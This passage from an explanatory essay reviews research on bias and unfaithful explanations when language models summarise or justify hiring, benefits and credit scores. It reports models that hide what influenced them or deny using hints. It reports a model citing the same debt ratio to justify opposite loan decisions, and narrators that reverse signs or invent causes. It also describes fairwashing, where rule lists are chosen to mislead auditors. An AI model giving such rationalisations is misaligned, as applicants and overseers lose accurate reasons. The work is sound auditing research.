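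The measures can also be unreliable. Rickman dropped a third sentiment tool because it rated the original records differently when only the person's gender changed. The two remaining tools barely agreed (correlation 0.09). Counts of specific words and examples of omitted conditions show more clearly what a care manager might miss, although Rickman did not test whether the differences changed anyone's care.

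The results suggest that a summary's format could matter as much as the model. Nghiem and colleagues required neutral pronouns and tied three of the four sentences to listed tasks, which left less room to omit or soften facts. A hiring assistant that writes more freely might behave more like Gemma did with the care records, but none of these studies compared the two formats directly.

### Changes in bias between model generations

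When language models score applicants directly, their bias often runs opposite to the discrimination that field experiments have found among employers. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models the same 24,024 pairs of fictional candidates for real entry-level jobs in the United States. The candidates in each pair differed only in whether their name was distinctively Black or distinctively white. For each candidate, the model was asked whether the employer should arrange a phone screen, and it answered "yes" or "no".

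GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, answered yes for applicants with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than for those with Black-sounding names. This gap was larger than the 1.6 points that Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) found in a field experiment with 108 large US companies. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results were no longer significant after a correction for testing many models.

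The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models favoured women by between 0.18 and 5.80 points. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap. It returned a yes for about a quarter of candidates, so the gap implies rates of roughly 28% for women and 22% for men. That is an impact ratio of about 0.79, just under the four-fifths threshold. No other gap in the audit comes close to that threshold.

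These results are evidence that the gap has reversed since GPT-3.5-turbo, but weaker evidence of a difference between model generations, because the audit includes only one model from 2023. Model size may also matter. Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black names by 3.01 points, while the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, released four months later, showed no significant gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to align models with their intended behaviour caused the reversal, but they did not test this.

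An audit's design can also affect which group a model favours. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reviews an earlier audit, JobFair, in which seven of ten models showed bias against men in at least one industry. GPT-3.5 showed significant bias in every industry tested, apparently also against men, whereas Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men. The paper also describes a study in which ChatGPT repeated the gendered language of job advertisements when it evaluated candidates.

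Newer audits don't always find an advantage for women and minorities either. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on résumés designed for Singapore. The résumés had no names, but an applicant's languages could suggest ethnicity and their hobbies could suggest gender. Résumés with cues associated with Chinese or Caucasian men did better than those with cues associated with Malay or Indian women. Developers may have reduced bias against familiar American names without addressing subtler or more local signals, but the audits do not establish this.

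Text written by a model can also carry such signals. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) reports that gender was still recoverable from German résumés written by language models after researchers had anonymised them and made the wording gender-neutral. It suggests grammatical gender and word choice as possible sources of the signal. The study did not test summaries, but it weakens the assumption that a text without a name reveals nothing about an applicant's group.

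A model with no directional bias can still give paired candidates different answers more often than a biased one. In the American audit, GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no significant racial gap, but it gave the two candidates different answers in 1,775 pairs, favouring the white name in 871 and the Black name in 904. GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers in only 1,396 pairs, but favoured the white name in 953 of them. Gao and colleagues do not report reruns under the same name, so some of these differences may be noise.

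### What a name-swap test cannot detect

The summary audits offer little evidence that assistants routinely add a large directional bias because of an applicant's name. In the hiring simulation, whole summaries left the groups' average ratings almost equal. The clearest exception is Gemma's summaries of women's care records, and Llama 3 did not show this problem. But the summarising models in all three studies are old by late 2026. The newer results come from models that answered yes or no, and bias in direct scoring may not carry over to summaries.

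Name-swap tests are also much better at finding disparate treatment than disparate impact, because they change only the name. Suppose an assistant describes every career break as a concern. It would summarise the same résumé identically under a man's name and a woman's, so it would pass the test. But if women applying for the job had more career breaks, the assistant would still describe them less favourably on average. To detect this, evaluators would need to compare summaries of real applicants and check whether the breaks mattered for the job.

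None of the summary audits gave the assistant an upstream score. Adding one might make the summaries more stable, because the assistant would have the same score to follow for every version of a file. But if the upstream model gave women lower scores, more stable summaries could pass on that disadvantage more reliably.

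## Acceptable reasons that hide the real ones

An assistant asked to explain a score usually has the score and the applicant's file, but no record of how the upstream model produced the score. It can therefore only write a plausible justification. The reason it gives may be true of the applicant and relevant to the job, yet have had no effect on the score.

A faithful explanation names the factors that produced an output, while a rationalisation gives an acceptable reason for an output that had another cause. In the earlier employment example, a woman with two years out of work scores 70 because the model deducts 5 points for each year. If her file also mentions a software project that finished late, an assistant might write that her score reflects concerns about meeting deadlines. But the model never received information about the delay, and she would have scored 70 even if the project had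 finished on time.

Rationalisations can also hide a pattern. In the example, the same deduction lowers 50 women's scores to 70. One woman's summary might mention a late project, another's a short stay in her last job, and a third's a missing certificate. A recruiter who read all 50 summaries would find many individual weaknesses but no sign that the same deduction had lowered every score.

### How well language models guess the real factors

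Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk Models?*, measured how often such guesses are right. They trained two models to predict default from 24 features of about 39,000 consumer loans. One was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and the other was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. For each of 500 loans, they gave three language models the borrower's data, the predicted risk and whether the borrower had in fact defaulted, and had each name the four features that had mattered most. They compared these answers with the features' calculated contributions, which for XGBoost came from a standard method called SHAP.

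| Who chose the four features | Share correct, logistic regression | Share correct, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 20% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 10% |
| Random choice | 17% | 17% |

In three of the six tests, the language models did worse than picking features at random. Geng and colleagues suggest that the models relied on general ideas about credit risk, which can point to the wrong features when a scoring model doesn't work the way a lender would expect. Adding two worked examples to the prompt helped, but the best result was only 52% for the logistic regression and 38% for XGBoost.

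### Fairwashing

Someone who wants to hide discrimination can search for a misleading explanation. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues demonstrated this in *Fairwashing* (2019) with a program called LaundryML. They imagined a company that faces an audit or a lawsuit over a model whose workings outsiders can't see. To explain its decisions, the company offers a simpler model, a list of rules such as "if the applicant has a degree, approve; otherwise, if the applicant has ten years' experience, approve; otherwise, refuse".

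LaundryML looks for rule lists that imitate the hidden model closely but look fairer. It searches for low values of

(1 − β) × misc + β × unfairness + λK.

- "Misc" is the share of people for whom the rule list and the hidden model disagree. The share for whom they agree is the list's fidelity.
- "Unfairness" is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions under the rule list, ignoring which group does better.
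- K is the number of rules, and λ is the penalty for each one, which keeps the list short enough to read.
- β, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the search gives to looking fair instead of imitating the model.

For example, suppose one list differs from the hidden model on 5% of people and has an unfairness of 0.13, while another differs on 9% and has an unfairness of 0.06. Both have four rules, and λ is 0.005. The search picks the list with the lower score. With β at 0.2, that is the first list, which scores 0.086 against 0.104. With β at 0.5, it is the second, which scores 0.095 against 0.110. The company can therefore raise β until the search picks an explanation that is less accurate but looks fairer.

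Aïvodji and colleagues tested the program on US census data, using a hidden model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The model's unfairness between men and women was 0.13. The best rule list matched 90.8% of the model's predictions, but its unfairness was 0.058, less than half the model's. Sex was the second most influential feature in the hidden model and the least influential in the rule list.

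Explaining one person's result was even easier, because the explanation only had to match the hidden model's prediction for that person. For each of 2,634 women with unfavourable predictions, the researchers measured unfairness among people with similar records. In every case, LaundryML found a rule list that gave the woman the same prediction as the hidden model and showed zero unfairness among those people. This task is closer to an assistant's, since an assistant also explains one applicant's result at a time.

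High fidelity offers little protection because an explanation that disagrees with the model on only a few applicants can hide a large gap between groups. Suppose a model approves 30 of 100 men and 17 of 100 women. An explanation that wrongly implies the model would approve eight of the women it refused reduces the apparent gap from 13 percentage points to 5. It still agrees with the model on 192 of the 200 applicants, or 96%.

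### What auditors can detect

Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that auditors can't reliably expose a misleading explanation by testing it on new people or after the company updates its model. The researchers built explanations for four datasets that were at most half as unfair as the hidden models. These explanations still matched the models' predictions more than 81% of the time on the hardest dataset and more than 96% on the easiest. They worked about as well for people whose data had not been used to build them, and they often transferred to other models. One that matched a neural network's predictions 95% of the time matched those of three other models 93% to 95% of the time.

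The researchers proposed measuring the opportunity for fairwashing instead. An auditor finds the lowest unfairness that any high-fidelity explanation can have. If that is far below the model's own unfairness, a company has plenty of room to choose a flattering explanation. This measures how easily a company could mislead people, but not whether it did.

Other checks test for signs of manipulation. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes comparing an explanation's fidelity across groups. In the example above, fidelity is 100% for men and 92% for women. That gap would be suspicious but not proof, because any imperfect explanation may fit one group better than another. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) simulated attacks that made a discriminatory feature look unimportant to two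 common explanation methods. The quality measure it proposes always rated the correct explanations above the manipulated ones, but real companies could try other attacks. A company can also choose which records to hand over. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) tests statistical methods for detecting samples that look fair but closely resemble the biased data they came from.

Popoola and Sheppard (2026) surveyed more than 300 publications in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* and concluded that after-the-fact explanations cannot certify that a model's reasoning is fair. That is a good reason not to accept an explanation as evidence of fairness, but auditors can still find unfair outcomes. In the census example, the hidden model's gap was 0.13 whatever the rule list showed. An auditor with the real predictions and each person's sex could have calculated it without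 reading any explanation.

### Rationalisation without an intention to deceive

Fairwashing is deliberate. Someone who knows or suspects that a model is unfair sets β above zero and picks an explanation to show an auditor. An employer that uses an assistant may have no such aim and may not know that the scores are skewed. Rubel and colleagues' distinction between laundering and masking applies here, because masking requires an intention to conceal.

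Ordinary instructions can still have a similar effect. An employer might sensibly tell its assistant to give only professional, job-related reasons. If the score came from a proxy that has nothing to do with the job, this instruction rules out the true explanation. The assistant must then choose another reason, and the most convincing one is likely to be a real detail in the applicant's file that is irrelevant to the score.

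An employer that gives an AI assistant an applicant's score and asks why the applicant received it is making a very similar request to the one researchers use to create examples of rationalisation. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) gave a language model the correct answer to a problem and asked for clear, convincing reasoning that led to it.

Training may add to the problem. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models stayed faithful to a source document when that was their task. In 65% of the Claude Sonnet responses it classified, the model reasoned that the source was misinformation and then departed from it in its output. When GPT-4o departed from a source, its reasoning usually didn't mention the change. DeepSeek-V3 stayed faithful in 81% of cases. The paper attributes these departures to alignment training, which is meant to make models behave responsibly.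 An assistant explaining a score might similarly replace an uncomfortable reason with a more acceptable one, although the paper did not test this.

The difference in intent affects who is to blame and how to respond. Penalties might deter a company from fairwashing, but they won't give an assistant the information it needs to state the real reason. The applicant and the recruiter may receive the same misleading sentence in either case.

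### What models leave out of their reasoning

Language models can also omit what influenced their decisions. The usual evidence comes from their chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Lanham and colleagues (2023) as showing that this text often rationalises an answer instead of recording how the model reached it. In the basic experiment, researchers add a cue that suggests an answer. The model's answers shift towards the suggested one, but its reasoning never mentions the cue.

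Chen and colleagues (2025) later found that models trained to reason at length also rarely acknowledged the hints that influenced their answers. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which such models denied seeing a hint they had demonstrably used.

Studies of hiring have found the same problem with race and gender. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), details such as a company's name and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates produced differences of up to 12% in interview rates between groups. Models could also infer a candidate's group from clues such as college affiliations, and their reasoning did not show the resulting bias.

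Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, searched for unmentioned influences more systematically. They tested seven models, most of them from 2025, on hiring, loans and university admissions. They had a language model suggest details that might affect decisions and write two versions of each file, one with the detail and the other without it or with its opposite. They counted a detail as an unmentioned bias if it shifted decisions significantly in one direction and the tested model cited it in its reasoning in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

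In hiring, five models showed an unstated preference for women, of 2.8 to 5.1 percentage points. Five favoured applicants whose applications suggested they were Black, by 2.7 to 5.1 points. In lending, five favoured women by 1.5 to 2.8 points. These preferences run in the same direction as the reversal that Gao and colleagues found in newer models. But three models also favoured loan applicants who seemed more proficient in English, by 2.1 to 4.8 points, and English proficiency could be a proxy for national origin.

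A model can use the same fact to justify opposite decisions. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that had identical finances and differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It described the ratio of debt to income as an insurmountable concern in the rejection, and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approval. A loan officer who checked the ratio in either file would have found it correct. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision changed, it mentioned religion in its reasoning only 12.4% of the time.

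A model can also mention a trait and still misstate its effect on the decision. For one race-related detail, Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned race in 67.5% of ordinary responses and GPT-4.1 in 6%. Grok sometimes added that such details were irrelevant to the loan, which would be false if they affected the decision. The researchers counted these disclaimers as mentions, so their method may have missed some hidden influences.

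Some of the individual figures are uncertain, because about a third of the detected effects have confidence intervals that include zero. The overall direction is more convincing, because across six of the models and all three tasks, every unmentioned gender effect favoured women and every unmentioned race effect favoured the minority group. *Small Changes, Big Impact* found that asking for reasons did not reliably reduce bias and may have increased it in some models.

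### Rates for newer models

Newer models still leave influences out of their stated reasoning, although the best recent evidence concerns users' preferences rather than applicants' race or sex. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 openly available models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. In one scenario, about a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the models also saw information that revealed someone's political leanings. This information appeared in either the user's message or a software tool's output, as either a plain summary or raw material such as emails and browsing history.

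Between 43% and 58% of answers followed the preference, depending on how the models received it. The researchers then checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. The share of answers that followed the preference silently is

share that followed × (1 − share of those that recorded the decision).

If half of the answers followed the preference and 40% of those recorded it, then 30% of all answers would have followed it silently.

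All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the information came from a tool than when it came from the user, and less often when it was raw than when it was summarised. They silently followed information from tools 3 to 21 percentage points more often than information from the user. Telling the models to attribute information to its source narrowed this gap for seven models but widened it for four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became less open about information from the user.

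An assistant may well receive a score from a tool and an applicant's details in a raw résumé, and these models disclosed least under those conditions. Another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, scored 0.71 to 0.73 at detecting which answers had followed a preference, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Giving it the reasoning along with the answers improved its score by at most 0.02. No comparable rates appear to exist for the leading closed models of late 2026, or for race and gender effects that those models don't mention.

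Researchers also disagree about whether leaving out a factor makes an explanation unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. The debt ratio might have contributed to Claude's decisions even though religion changed the outcome. But the explanation would still omit religion, the factor a loan officer looking for discrimination needs to know about.

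These studies all examined models explaining their own decisions. When an assistant explains an upstream model's score, even a full account of the assistant's own reasoning would not reveal how the upstream model works.

### Should generated reasons justify a benefits decision?

In *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration*, Pasquale and Malgieri (2024) argue that governments should not use language models to justify scores in benefits cases. They consider a hypothetical system that scores disability claims by comparing their wording with that of past claims. If the system is complex, it might find patterns that nobody could turn into a coherent reason, and an agency might then ask a language model to write an opinion that resembles past human decisions.

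Pasquale and Malgieri base their objection on due process, which requires an agency to identify the grounds for its action in terms people can understand. They argue that language models cannot do this reliably because the models predict the next word and do not understand the case. Even an accurate, unbiased opinion would be a "misleading post hoc construct" if it had no connection to how the system reached the score.

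Pasquale and Malgieri would still let a score speed up awards in the clearest cases without written reasons, subject to regular audits, but they would not let automation deny a plausible claim. Speed matters because more than 200,000 people probably waited too long in one year of American claims, when 36% of about a million applicants succeeded at first but 59% eventually did.

The premise about next-word prediction is the weakest part of their argument. A model that produces text by predicting words can still identify the real reasons when it has the right information or feedback. When Geng and colleagues gave their language models the correct ranking of features, the models reproduced it perfectly in all but one of 3,000 outputs, though they had done badly when they had to guess. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) used a learning loop in which a language model refined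 its explanations. On artificial data with known answers, those explanations had a correlation of 0.97 with the features' true importance, compared with 0.71 for SHAP.

Their conclusion holds without that premise. A model that has only the file and the score has to guess what the score was based on, however well it reasons. A caseworker with the same two documents would also have to guess. Better writing could make matters worse, because readers have less reason to question a more polished rationalisation.

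For the same reason, Eugene Volokh's proposal, which Pasquale and Malgieri discuss, sets the wrong test. Volokh would accept machine-written opinions that experts could not distinguish from those of human judges. A convincing rationalisation would pass that test as easily as a faithful explanation.

Defenders of generated reasons can reply that people rationalise too. The judge who sentenced Eric Loomis may have done so when explaining a decision that matched a COMPAS score. If the law tolerates this from judges, it seems inconsistent to demand more from a machine. Machines are also easier to test than judges, as Kim and Eisler point out, because their outputs are reproducible.

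Pasquale and Malgieri's best answer is that writing reasons can change the decision. A judge who starts with a snap judgement may return to the statute, find that the argument doesn't work, and rule differently. An assistant that must justify a fixed score can't change it. Like the assistant in the payroll example, it could write a persuasive case for 55 or for 85 from the same file. An employer could reduce this difference by letting the assistant report that it found no support for the score, but an assistant that can always find something plausible would rarely report that.

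The reply also wrongly compares generated reasons with human ones as if one replaced the other. In most of these systems, a recruiter or official reads the assistant's account and then gives a further explanation, so one rationalisation may rest on another. Human failings are a reason to check both accounts against what produced the score.

### What a faithful account requires

An assistant can explain a score faithfully only if it receives the upstream model's real feature contributions, meaning how much each feature raised or lowered this applicant's score. A person or another program must then check the explanation against those contributions. In the employment example, the only contribution is a 10-point deduction for two years out of work, compared with an applicant who had no time out. The employer interviews everyone who scores at least 75.

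| Sentence in the explanation | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| "The score reflects a project that finished late." | Fails, because the model did not use this information |
| "A gap in employment slightly lowered the score." | Fails, because the deduction was large enough to cost the applicant an interview |
| "Two years out of work lowered the score by 10 points, from 80 to 70." | Passes |

The check has to cover omissions as well as false statements, since leaving out the largest contribution can mislead as much as inventing one. It should also include rerunning the upstream model with the named feature changed. Here, changing the project's finishing date would leave the score at 70.

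Calculated contributions can themselves be wrong. SHAP's correlation of 0.71 on artificial data leaves considerable room for error, and attackers can manipulate SHAP's output. Popoola and Sheppard also cite evidence that explanations tend to be less accurate for demographic minorities, so an employer should compare the results of these checks between groups. Geng and colleagues' nearly perfect results covered only ranked lists of features. Turning contributions into prose leaves more room for mistakes about size, direction and cause.

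## Summaries and explanations in lending

US law entitles rejected borrowers to know why they were rejected, so lenders were explaining scores in words long before language models existed. The upstream model estimates the risk that an applicant will default. A second program calculates how much each feature contributed to that estimate. The lender then assigns reason codes to the features that raised the estimate most. These codes are standard phrases such as "debt-to-income ratio" or "insufficient cash".

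An assistant can turn this material into a credit memo or a denial notice. The loan officer gets the memo before the decision, so a mistake in it can change who gets a loan. The applicant gets the notice afterwards, so a mistake in it may lead them to fix or dispute the wrong thing.

### How SHAP divides up a score

SHAP, the most widely used method for calculating contributions, adds the facts about an applicant one at a time and records how much each one changes the estimate. The order can matter, so SHAP averages the changes over every possible order.

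Suppose a lender's model puts the average applicant's risk of default at 20%. One applicant has high debts, a new job and a long credit history. The debts alone would raise the estimate to 30%, and the new job alone would raise it to 24%. Together they raise it to 44%, because the model treats high debts as more dangerous when the job is new. The debts therefore add 10 points if they come first and 20 if they come after the job, which averages 15. The job adds 4 or 14 points, which averages 9. The long credit history lowers the estimate by 4 points in any order. The contributions add up to the final estimate:

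20 + 15 + 9 − 4 = 40%.

A faithful memo might state that high debts and, to a lesser extent, a new job raised the applicant's risk to 40%, although a long credit history helped. The table shows three ways an assistant could get this wrong.

| Error | What the assistant might write | What the contributions show |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped feature | "The main concern is the applicant's new job." | The debts mattered more |
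| Changed sign | "A long history of borrowing added to the risk." | The credit history lowered the risk |
| Invented cause | "The applicant has little in savings." | The model received no information about savings |

A loan officer could find any of these sentences convincing. The first two even mention facts that are in the file.

### Errors in narrating the numbers

*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system for this task, developed mainly at MIT. Its Narrator, built on GPT-4o, writes a narrative from each feature's name, value and SHAP contribution. In one example, a house's living area of 2,090 square feet added $16,382 to its predicted price, and the Narrator wrote that it added about $16,400. A second program, the Grader, scores each narrative for accuracy, completeness, style and length. A company can use these scores to hold back poor narratives and show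 users a chart instead.

The Narrator scored well, especially when given a few human-written examples. But during development the Grader regularly missed contributions with the wrong sign when the feature values were correct, so the researchers added an explicit instruction to check the signs. They tested the system on data about house prices, students, mushrooms and computer files, but not loans.

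*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) describes a credit case in which the narrative contained all three kinds of error. The applicant earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The upstream model put the risk of default at 94%, mainly because of the size of the loan. The narrative omitted the loan's size and attributed the high risk to the applicant's age, income and business plans, although each had slightly lowered it. Age was not among the four main factors the researchers had supplied.

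This was one case involving a language model that was tiny by current standards, so it does not show how often such errors occur. Pratama and Tseng suggest that the model's general associations about credit overrode the figures in its prompt. They had told it to use only the supplied factors, and nothing in the system checked the result.

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) provide much better measurements in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*. They trained an upstream model on 1,000 German loan applications from the 1970s, leaving out sex, age and whether the applicant was a foreign worker. For each of 100 rejected applicants, five language models received the applicant's details and the three largest SHAP contributions, and each wrote an explanation of up to 250 words. Another language model extracted the claims from each explanation so the researchers could compare them with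 the correct figures.

| Language model | Feature values correct | Signs correct | Order of importance correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 92.7% | 93.0% |
| Mistral Large | 90.0% | 81.0% | 72.3% |
| Ministral 14B | 91.7% | 67.8% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.1% | 60.5% | 74.0% |

GPT-4o-mini almost always reported the applicant's details correctly, but it often got wrong whether they had helped or hurt the applicant. A loan officer who checked its explanation against the application would therefore find few of the mistakes. To catch the rest, the officer would need to see each detail's contribution to the score.

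Many of the wrong signs came from facts that sound bad but lowered the estimated risk in this data, such as having no checking account or a credit history labelled "critical". GPT-4o-mini never described these correctly. Across this dataset and three others on employment and education, 86% of the sign errors presented a helpful fact as a reason for the rejection. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements "plausible falsehoods".

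This pattern worsens the risk of laundering bias because reviewers can't question a strange or unfair rule that an upstream model has learned unless they see it. An assistant that replaces surprising contributions with sensible ones is most likely to hide the rules that reviewers most need to question.

Checking the text afterwards should catch many of these errors. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, describe a system that extracts the values, signs and ranks from a draft, compares them with the SHAP table and sends corrections to the writing model. Ordinary software can produce these corrections because the comparison needs no judgement about style. Geng and colleagues found that language models guessed the real factors badly but repeated a supplied ranking almost perfectly. They recommend using language models to narrate contributions, not to calculate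 them.

### Who gets the worse explanation

Audits of language models that write narratives explaining another model's score are very rare. Van den Bulck and colleagues knew of no study, apart from their own short exploratory paper, that had compared such narratives between social groups. Other work, such as *Communicating Credit Risk with Large Language Models* (Zandi, Kostesku and colleagues, 2026), examines whether language models can explain credit models to the people who use them.

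Van den Bulck and colleagues had each model write three versions of every explanation. One prompt included the applicant's real protected traits, a second omitted them, and a third changed one of them. Changing only one trait works like a name-swap test. If groups still received different explanations when the prompt omitted the traits, something else in the applicants' files caused the difference.

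The differences in accuracy came mostly from the rest of the file. GPT-4o-mini tended to name the applicant's checking account as the most important factor, whatever the SHAP ranking. This was correct for 57% of the men but only 38% of the women. As a result, its explanations named the right factor for 90% of men and 65% of women. The model applied the same wrong assumption to everyone, so leaving out the applicant's sex would not correct it.

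The employment data shows the same effect on signs. One to five years of experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o-mini reversed its sign in 37 of 39 cases. Twice as many women as men had that much experience. GPT-4o-mini got the sign of the most important feature right for 70% of men and 37% of women.

Differences in tone and content came mainly from the protected traits themselves. When the researchers changed older loan applicants' ages to 25, GPT-4o-mini's explanations became slightly more negative. In data on law school applicants, for 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white applicants, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added that race and gender had played no role in the decision. These disclaimers took up space, so explanations with them covered fewer of the applicant's other details. If a lender asked for short denial notices, such disclaimers might likewise displace details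 more often for non-white applicants.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 showed no significant differences in accuracy between groups, and none of any kind when the prompt left out protected traits. But with only 100 applicants per dataset, the researchers could easily have missed small differences. Lenders that run small models on their own computers to protect customers' data may get worse results than these.

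The audit measures what the narration adds to a decision. By design, it does not assess whether the upstream score was fair, so it cannot show how well a narrative would reveal or hide a biased score.

### Language models that decide mortgages

Most audits in lending give a language model a loan application, with no upstream score to explain, and ask it to approve or deny the loan. They therefore test the model's recommendations rather than its explanations of a score, although some also examine the reasons the model gives.

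Bowen, Stein and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo real mortgage applications, changing only the stated race and credit score (*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, 2024). At average credit scores, the model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for white applicants. At low scores, the gap was 13.3 points. Telling the model to "use no bias" eliminated the approval gap and reduced the average gap in recommended interest rates from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points.

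Real lenders would be unlikely to tell a model an applicant's race. The 2025 revision, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, also found disparities when the researchers signalled race only through names or cities. They saw similar patterns in eight models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. However, they had estimated that a Black applicant would need a credit score about 120 points higher for an equal chance of approval, and that estimate fell to 52 points.

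#### Equal approvals and hidden information about race

A more recent audit found almost no racial gap in approvals. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), Tripathy and Buckmann of the Bank of England created 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. Each pair had the same finances and location, but one application had a name associated with Black Americans and the other a name associated with white Americans. Google's Gemma 3 12B approved 27.13% of the applications with Black names and 27.27% of those with white names. Its decisions differed in only 22 pairs, favouring the white name in 12 and the Black name in 10.

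The researchers then looked inside the model. Gemma processes an application through 48 layers, and each layer represents the text as a long list of numbers. At each layer, the researchers calculated μ, the average difference between the lists for Black and white names. To test whether this difference could affect decisions, they added a multiple of it to an application's own list, h:

new h = h + dαμ.

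α is the strength of the push, and d is its direction, +1 towards the average for Black names or −1 towards the average for white names. The researchers took 32 approved applications with white names and pushed them towards the Black average. At the highest strength, 40, pushes in some of the middle layers turned nearly all the approvals into denials. Pushing applications with Black names the other way had little effect. Qwen 2.5 14B was also more sensitive in one direction, but the effect was strongest for applications with Black names.

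The experiment is evidence that the model still contains information related to race and that this information can change a decision. It does not show that the model used it in ordinary decisions, where approvals were almost equal. The experiment also made a very large change, multiplying the average difference by 40, from about 1% of the size of an application's representation to roughly 40%. Differences between names from the same racial group had much less effect, but they were also smaller to begin with, which may partly explain the contrast.

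The results from changing the prompt are more relevant to a working lender. The researchers had another language model search for instructions that would lower approvals for Black names while keeping approvals for white names about the same. One prompt it found told Gemma to favour applicants whose presentation, including their name, resembled that of the most successful past borrowers. Approval rates were then 37.6% for white names and 10.0% for Black names. Another prompt never mentioned names or race but asked for "Professional Pedigree". Under that prompt, approval rates were 15.6% for white names and 7.8% for Black names.

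A lender could write something like the second prompt in good faith. A fair result under one set of instructions is therefore weak evidence of fairness under another, and a lender should repeat its audit whenever it changes the prompt or retrains the model. Tripathy and Buckmann tested only approvals by fairly small open models, so their results do not show whether hidden information about race also affects the wording of credit memos.

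#### Unequal reasons for the same denial

Name-based tests can also miss disparities that enter through an applicant's neighbourhood. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested for these with 8,373 real mortgage applications that lenders had denied. They showed each application to four small open models twice, once with its real neighbourhood and once with a mostly white neighbourhood of similar income in the same metropolitan area. The models had to approve or deny the loan and choose reasons for any denial from the nine codes, including "Other", that lenders use in federal mortgage reports.

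Three of the four models denied the original version significantly more often in most comparisons. The largest gap was for mostly Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama 3.1 8B denied 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the versions with a white neighbourhood. The ratio of the approval rates was about 0.69, which would fail the four-fifths rule if that rule applied to lending.

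Mistral 7B had almost no gap in its decisions but a large one in its reasons, which an audit of approvals alone would have missed. When it denied both versions of an application from those New York neighbourhoods, it gave "Other" as a reason for 51.3% of the originals and 7.7% of the versions with a white neighbourhood.

The models also gave reasons that had no basis in the prompt. A version of Llama adapted for finance cited credit history in 52.6% of denials for mostly Black neighbourhoods in Georgia and 45.9% of denials for the matched white neighbourhoods, although the prompt contained no information about anyone's credit history.

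Telling the models to avoid bias worked less reliably than it had for Bowen and colleagues. An instruction to ignore neighbourhood demographics cut Llama 3.1's average denial gap from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points, but telling Qwen 2.5 7B to be fair and follow credit law increased its gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points. Across the models as a group, that second instruction also made the use of "Other" as a reason more unequal. If a model responds to a warning about discrimination by giving vaguer reasons, the disparity becomes harder to trace.

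The setup probably exaggerates the bias a lender would see. The prompts included the percentage of minority residents in each neighbourhood but not credit scores, so the models had little financial information and an obvious clue about race. The prompts also used a format that three of the models had not been trained on, which may have weakened the instructions to avoid bias.

A language model's stated reasons need as much checking when it makes the lending decision itself as when it explains another model's score. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) checks the reasons a language model gives for its own decisions against SHAP contributions calculated from those decisions.

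### The duty to give the real reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending on grounds such as race, sex and age. Regulation B, which implements the act, gives people refused credit a right to the reasons. As Agarwal and colleagues note, the lender must give specific reasons, including the main ones, and citing its internal standards is not enough. The regulation's official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored.

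A plausible reason can therefore breach the rule. In the earlier example, the main reasons for the 40% risk were high debts and a new job. Suppose the assistant writes a denial notice that cites "limited credit history", a common reason for refusing a loan, even though the applicant's credit history had lowered the risk. The applicant might spend a year building credit when paying off debts would have helped much more. A lender that chose the false reason deliberately would be fairwashing, but the notice would be inaccurate even if nobody meant to mislead.

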